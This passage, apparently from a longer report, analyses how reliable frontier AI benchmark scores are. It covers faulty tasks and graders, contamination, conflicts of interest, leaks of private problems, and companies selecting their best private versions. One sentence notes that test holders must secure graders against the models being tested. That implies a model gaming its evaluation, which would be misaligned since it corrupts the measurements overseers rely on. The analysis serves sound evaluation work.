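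SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a public set of 500 programming tasks. Each asks a model to fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each task in a larger collection and removing the faulty ones. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

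- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes. One required a function called "get_annotation", although the task never mentioned that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks only. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test. If all 82 were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be about 84%, only three points above the best score.

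Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the software's developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned in training. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and a model without such knowledge would probably have lost most of them. Faulty tasks can reveal contamination because a model has little chance of passing them unless it learned details of the solution in training.

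OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI later audited that test's 731 public tasks too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, with a researcher making the final decision. In the other, human engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

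A reader cannot find a benchmark's ceiling by subtracting the share of faulty problems from 100%, because models can pass some faulty problems. For SWE-Bench Pro, that subtraction gives a ceiling of around 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. It failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents judged broken and at least 105 of those that the engineers did. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

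OpenAI's first audit would have missed many errors that give models undeserved points, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. An audit that starts from failures mostly finds errors that lower scores, and correcting only those can make the new scores too high.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also has disputed answers. When reviewers checked it with the help of subject experts and AI models, only 668 questions passed the first stage, which required both the question and the answer to be correct. The other 1,832 were not necessarily all wrong, and the reviewers went on to repair the flawed ones they could fix.

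Ballon and colleagues did a lighter check of Omni-MATH. A mathematician read all 4,428 problem statements twice but did not systematically check the answer key. The mathematician edited 647 problems (14.6%), and many edits only fixed formatting or restored missing information. But 247 problems (5.6%) were unsuitable for a grader that compares a final answer with a stored one. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 depended on an image, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were empty, duplicated or otherwise useless (a few belonged to more than one group).

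These error rates are not directly comparable, since the reviewers looked for different things and some examined only the problems that models had failed. But they make it unlikely that FrontierMath was unusually careless work. A different advantage of openness is that anyone can find an error and prove it to others, as with the pair (9, 2).

### When the grader is wrong

Ballon and colleagues also studied grading by language models, which is common when answers can take many forms. They had five leading models solve the 4,181 suitable problems in Omni-MATH. They graded the answers twice, first with Omni-Judge, a small model that the test's creators had trained to grade answers, and then with GPT-5 mini, a stronger general model.

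The choice of grader changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading. The two graders also differed more on harder problems. For one of the five models, they differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points on the hardest.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5, to find out which grader was right. In 14 of them, the problem or the answer key was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. Most of its errors came from misjudging whether two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected a correct answer because GPT-5 had simplified a fraction differently.

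The 96.4% is a share of only the disagreements. The graders disagreed on just 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge misgraded perhaps 7% of all the model's answers, plus any that both graders misgraded in the same way. That error rate is still large enough to matter when leading models are a few points apart.

GPT-5's total score was almost the same with either grader, although the two disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have passed nearly as many wrong answers as it failed right ones, so its errors mostly cancelled out in the total. For some of the other models, they did not. A holder who checks a grader only by total scores could miss these errors.

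A stronger grader doesn't help with a bad problem. For 28 of the 61 problems that depended on an image, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asked for an estimate and awarded up to 20 points for closeness. GPT-5's estimate should have earned 18.44 points, but the grader gave it zero because it did not match the exact answer.

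FrontierMath avoids much of this because its answers are numbers or other mathematical objects, which a program can check without interpreting prose. The January correction showed that such a program can also contain a mistake. If a model grades a private benchmark, readers should ask which model it is and how often human experts agree with its verdicts on hard problems.

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated runs

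There is another way to look for a ceiling, which doesn't require finding the errors. The holder can run a model many times and see whether some problems remain unsolved. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

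1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@N is therefore at least as high, on average, as the score from a single run, so the two aren't directly comparable. For example, GPT-5.4 had a pass@10 of 38% on version 1 of Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored the same in a single run.

In some earlier experiments, pass@N had grown in proportion to the logarithm of N. If that pattern continued, each doubling of the number of attempts would add the same number of points, and the score would eventually approach 100%. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the pattern held for FrontierMath by running GPT-5 on the 290 private problems then in Tiers 1 to 3, 32 times each. Epoch used ten times its usual token budget, and a software bug made the model run at medium effort instead of high.

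| Attempts (N) | Problems solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling. If that continued, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing, so Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. To check this, Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them.

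This check can't prove that a problem is out of reach. After 132 failures in a row, the model could still have a 2% chance of success on each attempt. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it at least once, but Epoch would still want to call the problem "within reach".

Epoch then added other runs it had on file, including 16 by ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could search the web. Across all 127 runs, models solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Most of these problems were solved by more than one group of models. In its 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because of its web search.

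For its final estimate, Epoch started from the 57%, then added 7 points for what further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve and 6 for further runs of the other models, giving a limit of 70%. This limit is generous because Epoch assumed that none of these gains would overlap, but the 6 points for the other models were a guess. Epoch then allowed 10% for errors in the test and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

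### Why later scores passed the estimate

Eight months later, Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch's estimate could still be right, because it was about what the models of October 2025 could do with unlimited attempts at version 1. Both the models and the test have changed since.

Newer models can solve problems that older ones never would. The best single run in October 2025 had scored 29%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on the same version of the test. The trend is the same on Tier 4, where models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once before GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI put the number at 17 after that model's run, and it was 20 after the runs of GPT-5.4. Pass@N measures only what current models can solve, so it can't predict what the next one will learn.

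The errors probably mattered as much. Epoch had allowed for faults in 10% of the problems, but version 2 corrected or removed 43% of those in Tiers 1 to 3. That left between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems without a known fault, depending on how many of the faulty ones were public. Models had solved about the same number, 165, by October 2025. Part of this must be coincidence, since models could have solved some of the faulty problems anyway and must have failed some sound ones. But it suggests that many of the problems that looked too hard were faulty. Several of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times each may also have had faults, such as a wrong answer key, that more attempts could not have overcome.

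A flat curve of repeated runs could therefore reflect either the limits of the models or faults in the test, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. Running the October 2025 models on the corrected problems would help. If they solved many problems they had always failed before, the fault was in the test.

Repeated runs are better at showing that a problem is sound. FrontierMath aims for problems on which a guess has less than about a 1% chance of being right, so when a model's answer matches the key, the key is probably correct. Models have now solved each of the 41 private problems in Tier 4 at least once, which suggests that the tier's ceiling is at or close to 100%. This inference is weaker if the model had seen the key, or if reviewers had used similar models' answers to correct the key. OpenAI, whose model solved the last of the 41, has access to part of the key.

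## Conflicts of interest and leaks when few parties hold the test

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns most of its problems and can read many of the answers, while its competitors cannot. Anyone comparing an OpenAI model with a rival on this benchmark should know what access OpenAI has and whether the scores show any effect of it, although having access doesn't mean that OpenAI has cheated.

### How OpenAI's role became public

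The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. For the full benchmark, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

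Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that o3 had scored 25.2%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". It did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

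More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises a LessWrong post which said that they had signed confidentiality agreements covering the problems and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had not told all of them or named the company.

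The contract explains only part of this, because Epoch AI concedes it could have told every contributor that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name OpenAI. Some contributors might have refused to take part, since a hard test that a company can run whenever it likes helps that company improve its models.

Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had promised, in "a verbal agreement", not to train models on the problems (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, *Fortune*). A written promise would have been easier to enforce, although Epoch would still have had trouble detecting a violation. The promise, as Besiroglu described it, was also narrow, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several training methods and keeping the one that scores best. The AI critic Gary Marcus told *Fortune* that OpenAI should disclose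 any direct or indirect use of the material, including training on new problems derived from it.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, responded on Twitter that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o1 or o3 in any way, and that OpenAI had not trained on problems derived from it, inspired by it or aimed at it. According to McAleese, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

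The timing makes this plausible, because OpenAI announced o3 only a few months after the first problems were written. Epoch's own score for o3 later differed from OpenAI's, but the difference has possible innocent explanations. However, the denial covers only o1 and o3. OpenAI already had the problems when it developed all its later models, so for those models readers have to rely on the verbal promise and whatever they can infer from the scores.

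Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly. The benchmark's web page now mentions OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch's other remedy was a holdout set.

### What the holdout sets withhold

Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that a holdout set already existed and that OpenAI had never seen it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, soon explained that Epoch was still developing it. So nobody could have used the set to check o3's score of 25.2% when OpenAI announced it. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on the holdout set.

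Epoch ended up with two holdout sets, and they don't offer the same protection:

| Part of the original benchmark | OpenAI has everything | Partly or fully withheld | What Epoch withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base set (Tiers 1 to 3), 300 problems | 250 | 50 | Solutions only |
| Tier 4, 48 private problems | 28 | 20 | Statements and solutions |

OpenAI has the statements of all 300 problems in the base set but lacks the solutions to 50, so it can't simply train a model on those answers. But it could hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or run a model many times and take the most common answer. The second method would hardly have worked when the best models solved 2% of the problems. Now that they solve around 90%, a company with the statements could reconstruct most of the answer key. Withholding only the solutions therefore protects a benchmark less as models improve.

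The Tier 4 holdout is stricter, though Epoch has had to send its problem statements to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models, as with the manual runs on the ChatGPT website. Epoch's changelog does not show how many of the problems removed in version 2 came from the holdout sets, so the current sizes may be slightly below 50 and 20.

### Looking for an unfair advantage in the scores

A model trained on the accessible problems should do better on those than on the withheld ones. Epoch has published this comparison for three OpenAI models on the original Tier 4. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test.

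| Model | Solved, of 20 withheld | Solved, of 28 accessible | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 5 (25%) | 3 (11%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 10 (50%) | 5 (18%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11 (55%) | 7 (25%) | 0.07 |

All three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, meaning the model did not seem tuned to the problems OpenAI could see.

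That is correct, but the statistical test is weak. GPT-5 Pro solved only eight problems, so it would have shown a significant advantage on accessible problems only if all eight had been accessible. If access doubled a model's success rate, from 15% on withheld problems to 30% on accessible ones, a comparison of 20 problems with 28 would detect the difference only about one time in six.

The results also suggest that the withheld problems are easier for these models, or that fewer of them contained errors. Either could hide an unfair advantage. If a model without special access would have solved 50% of the withheld problems and 5% of the accessible ones, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the accessible ones would be suspiciously high. To rule this out, Epoch could publish the same split for models from Google and Anthropic, which have no access to either group. If their models show the same gap as OpenAI's,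 the cause is the difficulty of the problems. But on a test as short as Tier 4, two models' gaps would have to differ by about 35 points to be significant, unless comparing the models problem by problem removed much of the noise.

Tiers 1 to 3 have more problems, but their holdout is still small. Assume that all 50 withheld problems remain among the 285 private ones, which leaves 235 accessible, and that a model solves a share p of them overall. If access makes no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is

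SE of the gap = √( p(1 − p) × (1/50 + 1/235) )

For p = 0.93 this is 4.0 points, so the model would have to score about 8 points higher on the accessible problems before the gap stood out. Exact tests are slightly stricter. If a model missed 20 problems in total, we would expect three or four of them to be withheld problems. Seven withheld problems among the 20 would give a p-value of 0.06, and eight would give 0.01.

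An undetected gap of just under 8 points could add about 6 points to the model's overall score, and leading models often differ by much less. A company's whole lead could therefore come from privileged access, and the holdout would probably not reveal it. Dividing the 285 problems into equal halves would reduce the detectable gap only a little, to about 6 points. Each half would need about 560 problems to detect a 3-point gap at this level of performance.

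Another kind of advantage would not show up in this comparison, however large it was. A company that studies 250 FrontierMath problems learns which topics the authors like, how they phrase questions and what form the answers take. If it prepared its models accordingly, their scores would rise on the withheld problems too. Some of that improvement would be real mathematical skill, but competitors without access don't have the same chance to prepare.

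A holdout is more informative when readers look at its score alone, because training on the accessible answers can't directly raise the score on problems a company has never seen. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 41 private problems now in Tier 4. If Epoch kept the same division in version 2, between 13 and 20 of those are withheld, and Astra missed at most one of them. Memorising the answers to the other problems could not explain that result. Holders should publish the holdout score separately, even though it is less precise. At a score of 93%, the standard error is 3.6 points for a holdout of 50 problems, compared with 1.5 points for the full 285.

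### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize divides its ARC-AGI tasks by who can see them. The numbers in this table are for the second version of the test and come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Practice and development |
| Semi-private, 120 tasks | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests through an API | Scores of commercial models |
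| Private, 120 tasks | A few trusted parties | Final scores in the prize competition |

The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its test sets "semi-private", a more accurate label than most. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, acknowledges that tasks sent to outside companies may leak over time. The foundation requires those companies to agree not to retain the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Its private set is better protected, but the foundation does not use it to score the leading commercial models, so their scores come from the semi-private set.

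ARC Prize can also look for leaks by comparing scores on its many public tasks with scores on its semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so public scores may be inflated. If semi-private scores catch up with them, the semi-private set may have leaked too. The comparison becomes ambiguous as both scores approach 100%, because the gap between them must then shrink even without a leak. FrontierMath cannot use this method because it has only 12 public problems.

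ARC Prize applies a similar check to open-source systems that outsiders submit. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on the first version of ARC-AGI, 3 points on the second and 15 on the third. The 3-point limit looks too tight. If a system solves half the tasks, its score on the 120 semi-private tasks alone has a standard error of 4.6 points. Unless the two sets match far more closely than random samples would, such a system would fail the check about half the time even if its score were legitimate. The limit makes more sense for systems that score close to 0% or 100%, where chance variation is smaller.

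ARC Prize also takes money from AI companies, but on different terms from Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. Its donors, whom it lists publicly, get no access to the semi-private or private tasks and cannot delay results. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result. These rules are still promises by ARC Prize, but a donor who has never received the tasks has much less opportunity to misuse them.

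### Other routes by which problems can leak

In June 2026, two holders of private tests made opposite decisions about whether to run them on the same model, given the risk that its developer would log the problems. From 9 June, Anthropic retained all prompts to its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, on every platform that offered those models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under these conditions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. But Epoch tested Fable 5 on the private FrontierMath problems, The Decoder reported.

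Unless Epoch had a special arrangement, Anthropic's servers therefore held the text of those problems for up to 30 days. They would not have held the answer key, and the retention policy was meant for safety monitoring. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported Anthropic's statement that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. The episode matters more for later Claude models than for Fable 5, which Anthropic had already trained by then.

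In September, after businesses complained, Anthropic began allowing eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. Willing recommends asking exactly what such an arrangement covers, since a provider may delete prompts but keep logs, safety signals or other data about them. A benchmark holder should ask the same questions, but would still have to trust the provider's answers, so some researchers propose running tests inside secure enclaves that the provider can't read.

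If a model's weights are public, the holder of a private test can run it through another hosting company instead of the model's developer. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on the American service Fireworks "for data security", after confirming on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well there. But Fireworks produced so many errors that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large as with all 290. Fireworks could also have logged the problems, though it had less reason to want them than a company building its own models.

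People can leak problems as well. Every FrontierMath author knows at least one problem and its answer, and reviewers know others. Epoch told contributors not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors such as Overleaf, but an author can still break these rules without anyone noticing, for instance by pasting a draft into a chatbot to see how hard it is. One leaked problem matters little on a test of 285, but on Tier 4, which has 41 problems, it is worth 2.4 percentage points.

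Holders also have to secure their private grading systems against the models they are testing.

### Holders who do business with the companies they test

Some test holders earn money from the companies whose models they rank. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale AI's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also evaluates. Such a holder might design tests that suit its customers. Even if it doesn't, the questions it writes for a test may resemble the ones it sells as training data, and the same experts may work on both.

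Bansal and Maini tried to measure the effect of shared experts with a simulation in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's response was better.

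| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On the rating scale that Chatbot Arena uses, Claude's verdicts put the copy trained on its own answers 81 points ahead, while GPT-4o's put the two copies 7 points apart, so the choice of judge clearly matters. Bansal and Maini also calculate a separate "self-bias" for each judge, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two judges may evaluate differently. The data can't support that, because both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. Claude may favour its own style while GPT-4o is neutral, or the copy trained on Claude's answers may really be better and GPT-4o's bias conceals it. Judges with no connection to either copy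 could have settled the question.

The experiment also used AI models in place of human experts. Bansal and Maini note that SEAL's rankings at the time did not show such an effect. Maini works for DatologyAI, a data-curation company. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any test in which people or models judge the quality of an answer. It matters much less for FrontierMath, where a program grades the answers.

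Bansal and Maini propose that test holders publish their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from the staff who run tests, as banks separate some departments. Truong and colleagues raise a similar worry about holders that charge for access or offer consulting.

Epoch AI has commercial ties besides the one with OpenAI. xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch disclosed this and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results, however well a model does. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, so the payment evidently did not secure a flattering result. Epoch also charges for the programs that check solutions to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection of unsolved problems. It uses the fees to help pay for new problems and has committed to offering access on uniform terms, with no exclusive deals. This is better than the original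 arrangement with OpenAI because any advantage is at least open to every company that can pay.

### Choosing the best of many private tries

A company can also gain an advantage without seeing any hidden problems if the holder lets it test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena allowed this. They studied about two million comparisons between models and identified unreleased models by sampling the site's traffic from January to March 2025. Besides Meta's 27 models, they found 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and the samples contained none from academic laboratories.

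Trying more versions raises the expected best score even if they are all equally good, because each score includes luck. If the chance errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of two scores will on average be 0.6 standard errors above the true value, the best of ten 1.5 and the best of 27 about 2.0. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy received 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A company could have kept the higher score. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck.

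Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best-scoring one raises the score more. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper is inconsistent about its size. A summary of the findings gives about 100 points from 10 versions, while the full description gives about 50 points from 20.

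LMArena, which now runs the site, disputed the larger figure and several others. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said its rules for pre-release testing had been in place since March 2024, and promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions. It also argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as users cast new votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena added that only the released model appears in the ranking.

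New votes will gradually correct for luck, as LMArena says, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from picking the version that best suits the site's users. Under LMArena's old rule, a model could enter the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Its first published score, which usually gets the most publicity, therefore included the votes that had helped the company choose that version. If the company then releases a different version to the public, the score is for a model that nobody else can use.

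Something similar happened with Llama 4, whose leaderboard version was an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human judges. The site's operators wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised. They released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the publicly available version and changed their policy.

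Singh and colleagues also found that companies with closed models received more of the site's data, which they could use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. In a reply on the website of Arena (formerly LMArena), the operators objected that the study put open models at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with only their weights public. The total, 38.6%, is close to the operators' figure.

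When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. A company with this data can evidently learn what Arena's users tend to ask and like. Several members of the team disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena's operators can check the team's experiments with identical copies against their own records, so the results don't depend on trusting Cohere's motives.

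A company can also pick its best-scoring version on other private tests. OpenAI, for example, can test as many versions of a model as it likes on the FrontierMath problems it owns. Luck would raise the best score less than on Chatbot Arena, because every version faces the same problems and only varies by chance between runs. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time for each company, and permanently publish every score. A test's holder can enforce these rules only when it runs the test itself, so when a company reports its own score, readers should ask how many versions it tried.

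## Reproducing a score without seeing the problems

Readers who cannot see a benchmark's problems can still ask whether anyone else gets the same score. There are three ways to find out:

- The holder runs the same problems again. This shows whether the score depended on luck, special software or a large budget.
- Another organisation runs the same problems under an agreement with the holder. This can also expose mistakes or favouritism on the holder's part.
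- Another organisation writes a matched test, a new set of problems of the same kind and difficulty, and checks whether models do equally well on it. This can expose contamination, which would inflate every rerun of the old problems.

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. Epoch, which holds the benchmark, ran it on the released model and published a score closer to 10% on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

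The gap is about four times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI offered three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used a different set of problems (180 from November 2024, compared with Epoch's 290 from February 2025).

The difference between the problem sets can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 right answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. If the larger set included the smaller one and o3 failed all 110 of the added problems, it would still have scored 15.5%. A single run on 180 problems can't produce a score of 25.2%, since 45 right answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.

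The released o3 also differed from the version OpenAI showed in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize found the released model did significantly worse than the December preview on its own reasoning tests.

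So Epoch's rerun neither confirmed the 25.2% nor showed that OpenAI had made it up. Epoch would have needed the preview model and OpenAI's harness to do either. OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, but the higher one made the headlines. The lower figure was more useful to customers because it described the model they could buy. Epoch's results for the smaller o3-mini also differed from OpenAI's. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch gave similar reasons for the difference and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

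Outside testers can reproduce companies' scores more closely on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a public set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with its own runs. The largest difference was 2.8 points, far smaller than the 15-point gap for o3, and none was statistically significant. That significance test was rather lenient, because Epoch's standard errors of 2 to 3 points mostly reflect the choice of questions, which was the same for both sides. GPQA Diamond needs little more than a prompt, while a model working on FrontierMath runs code and reasons at length, so two testers' setups can differ in many more ways.

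### Settings that move a score

Epoch AI's log for the first version of FrontierMath records several of these differences. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit for each problem from 100,000 to one million because models were increasingly running out. The old limit penalised models that reason at length, since a model that reached it before answering got no point. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, strong models under the new limit, so older scores are not strictly comparable with newer ones.

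Calls to a model can also fail because of network or server errors, and Epoch has handled these failures in different ways:

| Run | What Epoch did about failed calls | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview), Tiers 1 to 3 | At least 10 retries, then no point | 21 of 290 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | At least 10 retries, then no point | 10 of 290 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | At least 10 retries, then no point | 3 of 48 |
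| Grok 4, Tiers 1 to 3 | Left the problem out of the score | 1 of 290 |
| Grok 4, Tier 4 | Went straight to grading, usually for no point | 8 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, sample from Tiers 1 to 3 | Retried until every call succeeded | 0 of 100 |

The 21 failures barely lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which was 10% and would have been 10.8% if it had solved those problems at the same rate as the others. As with Grok 4, such failures would lower a strong model's score more. If 7% of calls failed, a model that should score 94% would get only 87%. The drop would be smaller if the failures were concentrated on the hardest problems, which may be the case because long answers are more likely to time out.

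Leaving out failed problems avoids this penalty, but models are then scored on slightly different sets of problems. Epoch used to accept runs in which up to 1% of problems failed, and raised the limit to 2% in November 2025. It considered the effect well within the standard error, which is true for a single score. But 2% of 285 problems is five problems, and the best models' scores often differ by no more than that.

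The harness can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By contrast, different prompts and sampling settings gave OpenAI's gpt-oss scores between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a spread that chance could explain.

The company that hosts a model with public weights is another large source of variation. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. One host never received the instruction on how hard the model should think, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. The developer's own service is a natural reference, but it often has weaker data protection than other hosts. The holder of a private test may therefore have to choose between running the model properly and keeping the problems safe.

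Even the computer that runs a model's programs can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, under six settings for memory and processing limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but generous limits also let the model use methods that needed more memory. Anthropic recommends treating leads of under 3 points on such tests with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their setups. FrontierMath scores probably depend less on hardware, though Epoch stops each Python calculation after 30 seconds, and a faster machine gets more done in that time.

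### Scores that changed after publication

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed several times within about a day. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but Claude Fable 5.1's went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These changes are large enough to change the conclusion about which model is better. The p-values below are for Astra's lead, with two for each score as before.

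| Score for Fable 5.1 | Problems solved, of 41 | p-value for Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 87.8% | 36 | 0.13 or 0.22 |
| 83% | 34 | 0.03 or 0.07 |
| 78% | 32 | 0.008 or 0.02 |

The lead was statistically significant when the page showed 78%, but not in the first version. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Not every change favoured Astra, as Forlini notes that two Claude models gained on a health benchmark. But OpenAI also raised the score of its older GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and later said it might reverse the change because the higher figure came from an effort setting that customers could not buy.

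### What to publish with a score

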